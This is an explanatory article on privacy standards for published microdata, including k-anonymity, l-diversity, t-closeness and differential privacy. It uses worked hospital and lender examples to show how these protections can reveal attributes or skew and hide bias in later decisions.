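# How privacy-protected datasets reveal sensitive attributes and bias later decisions

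## What data publishers hide and how decisions are checked for bias

Hospitals, banks, schools and statistical offices hold records about people that outsiders want to use for research, planning or commerce. Many publish only totals, but some release microdata, which are datasets with one record per person. Microdata are more useful to researchers because they can answer questions that nobody thought to tabulate in advance. Before releasing a file, the publisher removes or blurs some of its contents to prevent readers from learning private facts about the people in it. This process is usually called anonymisation or de-identification.

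People use the released data to make decisions. For example, a bank fits a credit model to old loans, or a ministry allocates money by population. To check whether such decisions treat groups differently, for instance by race or sex, researchers need to know who belongs to which group, but publishers often hide or blur that information. Protecting people's privacy can therefore leave a group open to worse treatment, or prevent anyone from telling whether it happened.

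### The columns of a hospital table

Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, invented twelve inpatients of a hospital in upstate New York to show how anonymisation works and where it fails. The left half of the table below shows their records as the hospital holds them. The right half shows the same columns after the hospital has altered them for publication, except for the condition column, which it leaves unchanged.

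| Row | ZIP code | Age | Nationality | Condition | Published ZIP | Published age | Published nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13053 | 28 | Russian | Heart disease | 130** | under 30 | * |
| 2 | 13068 | 29 | American | Heart disease | 130** | under 30 | * |
| 3 | 13068 | 21 | Japanese | Viral infection | 130** | under 30 | * |
| 4 | 13053 | 23 | American | Viral infection | 130** | under 30 | * |
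| 5 | 14853 | 50 | Indian | Cancer | 1485* | 40 or over | * |
| 6 | 14853 | 55 | Russian | Heart disease | 1485* | 40 or over | * |
| 7 | 14850 | 47 | American | Viral infection | 1485* | 40 or over | * |
| 8 | 14850 | 49 | American | Viral infection | 1485* | 40 or over | * |
| 9 | 13053 | 31 | American | Cancer | 130** | 30–39 | * |
| 10 | 13053 | 37 | Indian | Cancer | 130** | 30–39 | * |
| 11 | 13068 | 36 | Japanese | Cancer | 130** | 30–39 | * |
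| 12 | 13068 | 35 | American | Cancer | 130** | 30–39 | * |

A real hospital file would also contain names and social security numbers. These are identifiers, values that are each enough to identify one person, and the hospital has already removed them.

ZIP code (the US postcode), age and nationality are quasi-identifiers. They don't name anyone, but together they help to single a person out, and an outsider may find them in another list. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) gives the standard demonstration. The body that buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees had given supposedly anonymous medical data to researchers and sold a copy to industry. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for twenty dollars. It contained each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and gender, and the medical data also contained the last three. Sweeney joined the two files on those columns and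 found the medical records of the state's governor. Machanavajjhala and colleagues cite an estimate that the same three columns single out 87% of the US population.

Condition is the sensitive attribute, the characteristic the publisher wants to keep outsiders from learning about a person. A protected attribute, by contrast, is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which decisions should not discriminate. In this table, nationality is the obvious protected attribute, and age would also be one in many settings.

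In work on anonymisation, sensitive and protected attributes can coincide but usually don't. Publishers guard a sensitive column such as disease or salary. They treat race and sex as quasi-identifiers, which matter only because they help to single people out, or leave them unchanged. Machanavajjhala and colleagues, working with 45,222 real US census records, treated gender and race as quasi-identifiers and salary class or occupation as the sensitive column. Their software could coarsen age in steps of five, ten or twenty years, but it could only keep race or erase it. A user of the anonymised table would therefore get all five racial categories or none, depending on what was needed to protect the sensitive column. Nearly two decades later, *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues, 2025) also treated race and gender as quasi-identifiers in its study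 of models trained on anonymised data. Writers on fairness add to the confusion when they call race and sex "sensitive attributes", because data publishers use that phrase for the column they are guarding.

### How publishers alter a table

Deletion, the bluntest method, removes a whole column, as the hospital did with names. Generalisation, also called coarsening, replaces exact values with broader ones. The hospital turned 13053 and 13068 into 130** and sorted exact ages into three bands. Suppression removes particular values, records or table cells, and it suits outliers. A lone 95-year-old patient would stand out in almost any age band, so dropping that record may be easier than widening the bands for everyone else.

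All of these methods publish true, though vaguer, information about real people. With randomisation, the publisher instead adds random amounts to numbers, swaps values between records, or changes some answers by chance. No single entry can then be trusted, but averages over many entries stay roughly right.

To make synthetic data, the publisher fits a statistical model to the real records and then draws artificial records from it. The hospital, for example, could count how many patients fall into each combination of age band and condition, then generate made-up patients in those proportions. No generated record belongs to a real patient, but the model can still reveal information about the real records, depending on how closely it follows them and whether the publisher added noise when fitting it.

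### k-anonymity

A publisher who has blurred a table needs some way of knowing whether the blurring is enough. The oldest of the standards in common use is k-anonymity, the requirement that every record share its quasi-identifier values with at least k−1 others. If E is any group of records that match on all quasi-identifiers, then

|E| ≥ k for every E.

In the hospital's original table, all twelve combinations of ZIP code, age and nationality are unique, so k is 1 and the table has no protection of this kind. The published version has three groups of four rows (1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12), so it is 4-anonymous. Someone who knows only a patient's ZIP code, age and nationality has at most a one-in-four chance of identifying that patient's record.

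To reach k = 4, the hospital removed the whole nationality column. With k = 2, it could have kept part of it. Each group of four happens to contain two Americans and two patients of other nationalities, so a release with the categories "American" and "other" would still have been 2-anonymous. The choice between k = 2 and k = 4, made with privacy in mind, also determines whether anyone outside the hospital can compare how it treats Americans and foreigners.

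### Identity, membership and attributes

An outsider can learn three different things from a release, and protection against one of them need not protect against the others.

Sweeney learned which record belonged to the governor. Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, call this identity disclosure and separate it from attribute disclosure, where the release lets someone estimate a person's characteristics more accurately than before. Making such an estimate is called attribute inference, and it doesn't require finding the person's record. In an example from Machanavajjhala and colleagues, Alice sees an ambulance take away her neighbour Bob, a 31-year-old American from ZIP code 13053, and looks up the 4-anonymous table. She can't tell which of rows 9 to 12 is Bob's, but all four patients have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis. Li and colleagues add that a wrong inference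 can also cause harm if the observer believes it and acts on it.

Alice also needed to know that Bob was in the table, which she inferred from the ambulance. Sometimes the release itself shows who is in the dataset, and membership alone can be revealing. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, gives a harmless example in its consultation draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). If a dataset comes from the members of a rowing club, and an outsider can work out that Alex's record is in it, the outsider knows that Alex rows. If the dataset came from the patients of an addiction clinic, the outsider would learn that Alex had sought treatment for addiction.

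### ℓ-diversity and t-closeness

k-anonymity limits identity disclosure and places no condition on the sensitive column, which is why it failed Bob. Machanavajjhala and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by chance. Take 60,000 records with three equally common sensitive values, unrelated to the quasi-identifiers, and sort them into 12,000 groups of five. About one group in 81 will have the same value throughout, which exposes some 740 people.

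Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, is the requirement that every matching group contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. The phrase is loose on purpose, and several exact versions exist. The weakest counts distinct values. A stricter one uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. If p(s) is the share of a group with sensitive value s, the condition is

−Σ p(s) log p(s) ≥ log ℓ for every group.

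A third version, recursive (c, ℓ)-diversity, directly limits how often the most common value appears in a group. It requires r₁ < c(r_ℓ + … + rₘ), where r₁, r₂, …, rₘ are the counts of the group's m values, sorted from largest to smallest.

The hospital can meet the weakest version with ℓ = 3 by regrouping the rows. It keeps rows 5 to 8 together, puts rows 1, 4, 9 and 10 under "1305*, 40 or under", and puts rows 2, 3, 11 and 12 under "1306*, 40 or under". Every group now has two patients with one condition and one with each of the other two, so Alice can no longer tell what Bob has. The entropy formula gives an ℓ of about 2.8 because the three conditions are not equally common within each group.

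Li and colleagues found this diversity requirement insufficient. Suppose 1% of 10,000 people test positive for a virus, and one matching group is half positive and half negative. The group is as diverse as two values allow, yet the release raises each member's apparent chance of infection from 1% to 50%. A group with 49 positives and one negative has the same diversity score as one with 49 negatives and one positive, although the apparent chance of infection is 98% in the first and 2% in the second. The score also doesn't account for how similar the values are in meaning. A group whose three diagnoses are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer is 3-diverse, but the release still reveals that everyone in it has a stomach condition.

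t-closeness compares each group with the whole table instead. Let Q be the distribution of the sensitive attribute over all records and P its distribution within one group. The requirement is that

D[P, Q] ≤ t for every group,

where D is a distance between distributions. Li and colleagues chose the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if probability were soil. It has the advantage of treating a salary of 3,000 as nearer to 4,000 than to 11,000. When the values are plain categories, all equally far apart, it reduces to half the sum of the absolute differences.

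In the hospital table, the overall distribution Q is 3/12 heart disease, 4/12 viral infection and 5/12 cancer. Bob's group in the 4-anonymous version is all cancer, so its distance from Q is ½(3/12 + 4/12 + 7/12), or about 0.58. After the regrouping, the largest distance for any group is about 0.17. A publisher who set the maximum distance t at 0.2 would have rejected the 4-anonymous version and accepted the regrouped one.

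t-closeness compares each group with Q, the distribution in the whole table, because Li and colleagues regard knowledge about the whole population as the reason for releasing the table. An observer who reads the table learns that five patients in twelve have cancer, and then learns something more about the group that a particular person falls in. t-closeness limits only this additional information about the group.

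### Differential privacy

k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness are properties of a finished table, so one can check them by counting rows. Differential privacy, which dates from 2006, is a property of the procedure that produces the release. It guarantees that the result would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. Write M for the randomised procedure, and D and D′ for two datasets that differ in one person's record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

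Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The parameter ε limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result, and a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.1 the probability can change by a factor of at most 1.11. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which is a weak worst-case guarantee. A common relaxation lets the probability exceed the bound by up to a small constant δ.

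*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completed in 2025, explains that under differential privacy, any privacy harm resulting from an analysis could have happened even if the person had not contributed data. This guarantee covers whether someone is in the dataset as well as their attributes. Unlike k-anonymity, it doesn't depend on guessing which columns an outsider might already know.

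Publishers achieve this by adding noise. Suppose the hospital wants to announce how many of its patients have cancer. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most one, so it is enough to add a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, with scale 1/ε. The published count is off by 1/ε on average. If five patients have cancer and ε = 1, the published count is typically around four to six. If ε = 0.1, the average error is ten, which makes the count useless for a hospital with twelve patients but is negligible for a city.

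Two further properties explain much of the method's appeal. First, privacy losses add up across releases, so two releases at ε = 1 are at worst equivalent to one at ε = 2. Second, later computation on a differentially private release can't weaken its guarantee unless it uses the original records again. A hospital can therefore add noise to its table of counts, generate synthetic patient records from the noisy counts, and publish those records under the same ε.

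Everything so far assumes a trusted body that holds the true records and adds the noise itself, the central model. In the local model, as OpenDP's *The Local Model* describes it, each person adds noise on their own phone or laptop before anything leaves it. The formula compares two values x and x′ that a single person might hold:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The textbook example of the local model comes from survey research in the 1960s. Each respondent privately flips a coin. On heads they answer a yes-or-no question truthfully, and on tails they flip again and report yes for heads or no for tails. A person whose true answer is yes reports yes three times in four, and a person whose true answer is no reports yes one time in four. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A single report doesn't prove what the person's true answer is, but the surveyor can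 still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes. If 40% of a large sample report yes, the true share is about 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 30%. Because everyone adds noise separately, the local model needs far more people than the central one for the same accuracy. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) lists distributed designs, which fall between the two, as a separate trust model.

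None of these standards bounds everything that a reader might infer about a person, and researchers have attacked releases that met some of them.

### Measuring bias in decisions

Studies of biased decisions mostly use three measures of the gap between groups. The protected attribute A is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Ŷ = 1 means that a person gets the favourable decision, and Y = 1 means that they truly qualify for it.

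- Selection-rate gap (also statistical parity difference): Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=1) − Pr(Ŷ=1 | A=0)
- Equal-opportunity gap: Pr(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1) − Pr(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=0)
- Accuracy gap: Pr(Ŷ=Y | A=1) − Pr(Ŷ=Y | A=0)

Arcolezi and colleagues use all three, but they call the equal-opportunity formula "equalized odds difference". Elsewhere, that name refers to a measure that also includes errors among unqualified people.

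Suppose the hospital runs a follow-up programme for people with cancer or heart disease and offers a place to every patient whose ZIP code begins with 130, perhaps because the clinic is nearby. Six of the twelve patients are American and six are not.

| | Americans | Others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered a place | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 |
| Offered a place, among patients with cancer or heart disease | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 40 points |
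| Correct decisions | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 33 points |

The rule has no selection-rate gap, but it turns away two seriously ill patients, rows 5 and 6, neither of whom is American. Which gap should count depends on how much one trusts the label Y. A diagnosis is fairly reliable, but loan repayment records exist only for people who got loans, and arrest records partly reflect where the police were looking. When the label is biased, the equal-opportunity and accuracy gaps are biased too, and the cruder selection-rate gap may be the safer guide.

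Other measures test individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar treatment. One divides the difference between two people's scores by the distance between their records, for every pair of people. The largest ratio shows how sharply the model's scores can differ between people with similar records. These measures need no group labels, but they can show no problem even when a whole group gets poor results.

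### Three routes to a biased decision

Protected data can lead to biased decisions by way of proxies, by way of uneven distortion, and by way of the missing attribute itself.

A proxy is a remaining feature that is correlated with the hidden attribute. Deleting nationality from the hospital's original table but keeping exact ZIP codes leaves a proxy, because both patients in 14850 are American and the two in 14853 are Indian and Russian. A rule that refuses patients from 14853 therefore refuses only foreigners, even if nobody intended it. This pattern is an accident of a made-up table with two patients in each ZIP code, but people do sort themselves by neighbourhood, and a model fitted to thousands of rows will pick up such patterns if they help it predict. AUC is the usual measure of how well the remaining columns predict the hidden attribute. It is the chance that a predictor ranks a random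 member of one class above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Anonymisation can also weaken a proxy, as it did when the hospital merged both ZIP codes into 1485*.

Privacy rules are not designed to stop this kind of inference. The EDPB draft gives the example of a bank that finds, in an anonymised file of old loans, that people with a certain combination of attributes tend to default, and then lowers the score of a new applicant who fits the pattern. The applicant was never in the file, so the bank's inference rests on a generalisation rather than the applicant's own record, and the file may still count as anonymous. This is a reasonable test of anonymity, but it does not protect the applicant from the lower score.

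Uneven distortion arises because privacy protection affects some groups' data more than others'. If the hospital publishes its patient counts by nationality with Laplace noise at ε = 1, each count is off by one on average. That is a sixth of the group for the six Americans and half for the two Japanese. Publishers often round negative counts up to zero, which inflates the smallest groups on average, so the errors need not cancel out. Gary Howarth, who worked on the NIST guidelines, points out that small groups tend to stand out and may need more noise to protect them, which makes the imbalance worse. Suppression tends to have a similar effect because the records that match few others are the natural ones to drop, and Arcolezi and colleagues suggest that this may affect some sub-populations more. Anyone who then uses the published counts to divide money, or trains a model on the remaining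 records, has poorer data on the small groups than on the large ones.

All three gaps are conditional on A, so they cannot be calculated directly when A is missing from the data. A reader of the hospital's 4-anonymous table can find that the ZIP-code rule is right for eight of the twelve patients, but not that it is right for five Americans and only three others. Repairs such as setting separate cut-offs for each group or giving one group's records more weight in training also require A. Some organisations deliberately withhold the attribute from the person or model that decides, a practice known as blinding. Blinding prevents direct use of the attribute, but an audit is still possible if somebody else keeps the column. If nobody keeps it, an auditor has to estimate each person's nationality or race from the remaining columns, which is the same inference the publisher was trying to prevent.

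## What the mathematics allows and rules out

Suppose a lender holds records of 1,000 past loan applicants, 500 from group G and 500 from group H. 80% of the applicants from G live in district 1, and 80% of those from H live in district 2. Its loan officers approved 40% of applicants from G and 70% from H, and each group's approval rate was the same in both districts.

| | Group G | Group H | Both groups |
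|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | 160 of 400 approved | 70 of 100 approved | 230 of 500 (46%) |
| District 2 | 40 of 100 approved | 280 of 400 approved | 320 of 500 (64%) |
| Both districts | 200 of 500 (40%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) |

The lender deletes the group column and passes the file to an analyst. The analyst can still guess G for everyone in district 1 and H for everyone in district 2, and will be right 80% of the time.

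Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination aware data mining*, gave a formal account of this weakness. They used background knowledge about who lives where to connect rules that look harmless, such as "refuse district 1", to discriminatory ones. In the lender's file, 270 of the 500 applicants from district 1 were refused. Someone who knows from a census that 100 of the 500 belong to H and the other 400 to G can work out that between 170 and 270 of those refused belong to G. The refusal rate for G in that district therefore lies between 42.5% and 67.5%, although the file no longer records who belongs to G. The true rate is 60%.

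### Average scores and cut-offs

The analyst now fits a model that predicts approval from district. It gives everyone in district 1 a score of 46% and everyone in district 2 a score of 64%. Members of G score 0.8 × 46 + 0.2 × 64 = 49.6% on average, and members of H score 60.4%. The gap has fallen from 30 points to 10.8.

It shrinks in two steps. Both districts contain people from both groups, so the districts' approval rates differ by only 0.6 × 30 = 18 points, where 0.6 is the difference between 80% and 20%. Both groups also have members in both districts, so their average scores differ by only 0.6 × 18 = 10.8 points. More generally, if the remaining columns are related to past approvals only through the group,

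gap in average scores = R² × gap in past approvals,

where R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the remaining columns explain. Here it is 0.6², or 0.36. Since R² is never more than 1, average scores can't exaggerate the old gap.

That condition matters. Suppose the officers had approved 30 points fewer applicants in district 1 than in district 2, but had favoured G by 10 points within each district. G's approval rate would then trail H's by 8 points overall. A model with only the district column would miss the preference for G, and its average score for G would trail H's by 14.4 points, so deleting the group column would nearly double the gap.

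A lender has to either approve or reject each applicant. If it approves everyone who scores above 50%, it approves all of district 2 and nobody in district 1. It therefore approves 20% of G and 80% of H, a selection-rate gap of 60 points, which is twice the gap the loan officers produced. If past approval counts as being qualified, the equal-opportunity gap is also 60 points. The two districts' scores are only 18 points apart, but the cut-off turns them into approval rates of 0% and 100%. Any cut-off between 46% and 64% does the same, while one outside that range approves everybody or nobody and leaves no gap. If the lender had a fixed budget of 550 loans, as many as before, it would approve everyone in district 2 first and draw lots for the last 50 loans in district 1, which would reduce the gap only to 54 points.

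If the data had kept the group column, the model would have scored G at 40% and H at 70%, and under the same rule the lender would have approved all of H and none of G. Deleting the column therefore reduces the bias compared with a model given every column, but increases it compared with the loan officers whom the model replaces.

### What t-closeness can limit

Publishers normally apply t-closeness to a column such as diagnosis or salary. If the lender applies it to the group column, with district as the only quasi-identifier, it limits how much the district reveals about the group. The whole file is half G and half H, and each district is 80% one group, so each district is at a distance of 0.3 from the overall mix. Merging the districts reduces the distance to 0 but removes all location information, so an analyst could no longer check whether a new branch in district 2 had brought in more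 applicants. If the lender can redraw the boundary instead, it can choose a distance between 0 and 0.3 and keep some location information.

| Larger group's share of each district | Distance t | Gap in average scores | Largest gap from a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3 | 10.8 points | 60 points |
| 60% | 0.1 | 1.2 points | 20 points |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. Let π be the share of G in the whole file. For any decision that depends only on the released quasi-identifiers,

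selection-rate gap ≤ t / (2π(1 − π)).

When the two groups are the same size, the gap can be at most 2t, and the lender's cut-off produces a gap that large. The limit is much higher when one group is small. If G made up only 10% of the file, t = 0.1 would allow a gap of 56 percentage points. This happens if half the applicants live in areas that are 20% G and the other half live in areas with no G. A lender who refuses everyone in the areas that are 20% G refuses every member of G and 44% of H.

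Ruggieri proved a general link between anonymity and discrimination in *Data Anonymity Meets Non-Discrimination* (2013) and developed it in *Using t-closeness anonymity to control for non-discrimination* (2014). The theorem uses α-protection, a standard for tables of past decisions. To apply the standard, an auditor chooses a measure of discrimination f, such as one group's refusal rate divided by another's, and calculates it within each context, such as a district. The table is α-protective if f stays below α in every sufficiently common context. In the lender's file, the refusal rates are 60% and 30% in both districts, so f is 2. Ruggieri showed that a t-close table is also bd_f(t)-protective, where the bound bd_f depends on f.

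Treating the past decision as the sensitive attribute and the group as a quasi-identifier shows why the bound depends on the measure. t-closeness then keeps the approval rate of every matching group within t of the overall 55%. The lender's original file satisfies this with t = 0.15, because the rates are 40% and 70%. The approval rates of two groups in the same district can therefore differ by at most 2t, or 30 points, and the ratio of their refusal rates can be at most (0.45 + t)/(0.45 − t), or 2. The original file reaches both limits.

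This bound applies only when the decision is the column that t-closeness protects. A hospital that enforces t-closeness on diagnoses limits differences in diagnosis between its matching groups, but does not limit how its staff treat foreigners. The bound also covers only contexts made up of whole matching groups and decisions already recorded in the table, so it does not constrain a later user who adds a surname column. A t-close table also does not show that the lender behaved well. To publish this file with t = 0.05, the lender would have to blur the group column or change some of the recorded decisions. A model trained on the result might pick up less of the old bias, but an auditor who relied on it would underestimate the loan officers' bias.

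Ruggieri used the theorem to adapt anonymisation software to counter discrimination. One of the adapted methods, Mondrian, coarsens several columns at once. Another, *SABRE* (Cao, Karras and colleagues, 2010), sorts records into buckets by sensitive value, then spreads each bucket's records across the matching groups.

Hajian's doctoral thesis, *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013), takes a similar approach. Hajian points out that merging ZIP codes can prevent discrimination by neighbourhood only if the publisher has listed ZIP code as a quasi-identifier, because generalisation changes only the quasi-identifiers.

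K-anonymity applied without a check for discrimination can increase or reduce measured bias. Hajian tested this on two standard datasets by extracting frequent patterns (combinations of values that many records share), making them k-anonymous, and counting the discriminatory ones before and after. In a file of German credit applicants, k-anonymity with k = 15 removed up to 94% of the discriminatory patterns and created none. In a file of US census records, it removed none, and at some settings 40% of the patterns that were discriminatory afterwards were new. Making the patterns non-discriminatory as well as k-anonymous required few further changes. With k = 5, k-anonymity alone changed the frequency of 39.5% of the census patterns, and doing both changed 42.1%.

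### Noise in large and small counts

Differential privacy does much less to prevent someone from guessing a person's group. Suppose the lender publishes the number of G applicants in district 1 with Laplace noise at ε = 1, and everyone already knows the district has 500 applicants. The noise has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4 people, so the published share of G typically differs from the true 80% by about 0.3 percentage points. Anyone who guesses that an applicant from the district belongs to G will still be right four times in five.

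In a village with five applicants, four of them from G, the same noise moves G's share by about 28 points, and in one release out of nine it makes G look like the minority. The standard deviation of a published share is √2/(εn) for a place with n people. To make district 1's share as noisy as the village's, the lender would have to lower ε to 0.01.

Synthetic data with a privacy guarantee has the same difficulty. *Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a multi-billionaire in a wealth dataset. A generator must either produce inaccurate statistics on the very rich or risk revealing something about that person.

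The lender could also randomise each applicant's group before publishing the column. At ε = 1, the best procedure for two groups reports the true group 73% of the time. District 1 then appears to be about 64% G, which is 0.14 from an even mix instead of 0.3. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas (2015), in *From t-Closeness to Differential Privacy and Vice Versa in Data Anonymization*, proved that randomising the sensitive column this way always yields a form of t-closeness. They call it stochastic because it applies to the expected mix of published values, not the actual one. They measured distance as a ratio, with 1 meaning identical. The largest ratio in the lender's file would be about 1.38, which is below their limit for two districts of equal size of about (1 + e^ε)/2, or 1.86 at ε = 1.

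Anyone can still estimate the true mix despite this theorem. The same correction as in the coin-flip survey, here (64 − 27)/(73 − 27), recovers 80%, with a standard error of about four points for 500 people. The link between district and group therefore remains in the data.

t-closeness fails in a different situation. If the lender publishes exact group shares for each district, someone who already knows the group of 499 residents can find the last one by subtraction. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas therefore derive protection equivalent to differential privacy from t-closeness only under t-closeness's own assumptions about what an observer knows before and after the release. A decade later, Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, reviewed both families of standards. Such models had promised to make costly case-by-case risk assessment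 unnecessary, and the review found that they may protect too little because of flaws in their definitions, or demand unacceptable trade-offs.

### Dalenius's goal and the smoking example

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter goal than any of these standards. Under his goal, access to published statistics should not let anyone learn something about a person that they couldn't have learned without the statistics. The lender's figures don't meet this goal. Someone who knows only that Ann lives in district 1 and that the two groups are equally large would put the chance that she belongs to G at 50%. After reading the figures, they would put it at 80%.

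Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proved that no useful release can meet this goal against every possible reader. A release is useful only if it contains something that readers couldn't already predict. Suppose a neighbour happens to know that Ann's overdraft, in pounds, is ten times the percentage of applicants approved in district 1. When the lender publishes that percentage as 46%, the neighbour learns that Ann owes £460, even if she never applied for a loan. The proof generalises this example by showing that, for any release with unpredictable content, there could be side information that reveals a secret only when combined with the release.

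Such side information is contrived, and the theorem proves only that it can exist. The usual natural example is a study finding that smoking causes cancer, which leads an insurer to raise the premium of a man it knows smokes. The study leaves him worse off whether or not he took part in it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) points out that if privacy is judged by comparing what an observer believes before and after a release, every finding of this kind counts as a violation.

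Differential privacy instead compares releases with and without Ann's record. With Ann in the file, 400 of the 500 applicants in district 1 (80%) belong to G. Without her, 399 of 499 do (79.96%). By this standard, the lender's figures barely reduce Ann's privacy.

### Does inference about a population violate privacy?

*Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, a joint statement by Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues, including Dwork and Naor, defends this standard. It discusses BISG, which predicts a person's ethnicity from surname and neighbourhood, and argues that such a prediction expresses a relationship between names, places and ethnicity, and "is not a privacy compromise, it is science". Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala had argued in 2011 that differential privacy can miss real disclosures when people's records are related. Both sides accept the arithmetic. Bun and colleagues'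 position depends on four premises, some stronger than others.

One argument is that the inference would be just as good without the person's own record. This is nearly exact for Ann in district 1. It is less so in the village, where removing a member of G changes the share from four in five to three in four, but the noise hides the difference. Kifer and Machanavajjhala object that other people's records can still reveal the person's attribute after their own is removed. For example, Bob might live in a household of ten with a disease so contagious that either all ten have it or none do. The hospital publishes the number of cases at the address with noise at ε = 1. A result of ten or more is about 22,000 times as likely if all ten are ill as if nobody is. Removing Bob's record would change the true count from ten to nine, and the noise hides that change well, yet everyone learns that Bob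 is ill. To prevent this, he would have had to persuade his whole household to stay out of the data.

It is hard to separate what a household reveals about its members from what a population reveals about them. A resemblance between neighbours also exposes Ann, but it is weaker and spread over 500 people. Differential privacy protects a single record, or a few if the publisher lowers ε enough to cover a family. Kifer and Machanavajjhala later proposed the Pufferfish framework, in which the publisher states which secrets need protection and how the records may be related. Pufferfish handles Bob's family better, but the publisher must defend those assumptions, and two releases that are each safe may not be safe together.

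Bun and colleagues also assume that a person loses privacy only through the use of their own data. This is a choice of definition, and Dwork and Naor's theorem is the best argument for it, since the alternative would treat all useful statistics as privacy violations. The theorem rules out protection against every inference by every reader, but a publisher can still block a particular inference, as the lender does by merging the districts, and accept less useful data. *Relative privacy threats and learning from anonymized data* (2020) offers a measure between the two positions: how much more an attacker can learn about someone in the dataset than about anyone else with the same visible attributes. By this measure, Ann's 80% would be no threat, while Alice's discovery in the hospital table might be a large one.

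A further premise is that the prediction isn't really about the individual. Bun and colleagues point out that a woman's BISG prediction can change when she moves house. Suppose Ann's surname is three times as common in group G as in group H. In district 1, where G outnumbers H by four to one, the odds that she belongs to G are twelve to one, or 92%. If she moves to district 2, where H outnumbers G by four to one, the odds drop to three to four, or 43%, although only her address has changed. The premise describes the prediction fairly, but a lender that refuses Ann because of the 92% is still making a decision about her.

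The premise also becomes harder to hold as predictions improve. In *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, Dwork, Smith and colleagues propose a deliberately extreme test. If an attacker can guess the sickle-cell status of 99.999% of the people in arbitrary datasets, the attack discredits the definition of privacy that the protection satisfied. In a completely segregated town, anyone could guess every resident's group from a differentially private table of groups by district. This case falls outside the test because the guess works only where district and group coincide, not in arbitrary datasets. That restriction is sensible for a general definition, but the residents' groups are still no longer secret.

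The last premise is that the knowledge is worth having, which the smoking example makes hard to deny. The lender's data support it as well. An auditor without the group column can combine the approval rates of the two districts with the census shares and solve

0.8g + 0.2h = 46 and 0.2g + 0.8h = 64

to get g = 40 and h = 70, the true approval rates of G and H. This works only because the officers approved the same share of each group in both districts, which the auditor would have to assume. The link between district and group that lets a model discriminate is the same one that lets the auditor detect it, and a publisher who merged the districts would lose both.

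On balance, Bun and colleagues better define what a publisher can promise to everyone in a large file, while Kifer and Machanavajjhala identify a real gap for families and other closely connected people. Neither position makes it acceptable for a lender to refuse applicants from district 1. Such a refusal is a question of discrimination, and lowering ε is a poor way to address it when the pattern survives anyway.

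### Fairness under differential privacy

A lender might want a model that is both differentially private and equally accurate for qualified people in each group. *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* (Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues, 2019) showed that differential privacy can rule out exactly equal error rates between groups, even when the learner knows the full distribution.

In the district example, suppose each group has 200 qualified applicants, 100 in each district. The rule "approve district 2" then accepts half the qualified people in each group, so its equal-opportunity gap is 0. If one qualified member of G moves from district 2 to district 1, the rule accepts 99 of 200 in G and 100 of 200 in the other group. A learner that must always be exactly fair can therefore never choose this rule on the new data. But a differentially private learner that chooses it with probability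 p on the original data must choose it with probability at least p·e^(−ε) on the new data. A learner can meet both requirements only if p is 0. The same argument rules out every rule that treats the two districts differently, so the learner can only approve everyone, approve no one, or hold the same lottery for all.

Allowing a small gap doesn't solve this if the learner has to stay within it every time. Two hundred moves are enough to put all the qualified members of G in district 1 and all those of H in district 2, which gives the rule a gap of 100 points. Each move can reduce the probability of choosing the rule by a factor of at most e^ε, so that probability never reaches 0. *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* (2022) notes that the conflict extends to approximate fairness. Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*, proved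 that learning can't be accurate, fair and differentially private at once, even in simple yes-or-no classification.

The conflict these results describe between privacy and fairness matters in practice mainly for small groups. At ε = 1, two hundred moves could lower the probability of choosing the unfair rule to about 10⁻⁸⁷ of its original value, which is positive but too small to matter to a lender. Cummings and colleagues therefore replaced certainty with high probability, showed that a private learner can then be approximately fair, and gave an efficient algorithm. A lender with 200 qualified people in each group could publish how many of them a rule accepts, with noise at ε = 1, and estimate the equal-opportunity gap to within about one percentage point. With four qualified people in a group, the noise on that group's acceptance rate alone would be about 35 percentage points.

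*The Impact of Differential Privacy on Group Disparity Mitigation* argues that fairness methods meant to help small groups are more likely to expose their records because they emphasize those records. If a learning algorithm counts each record from a small group five times, each person in that group has five times as much influence on the result, and hiding that influence takes five times as much noise.

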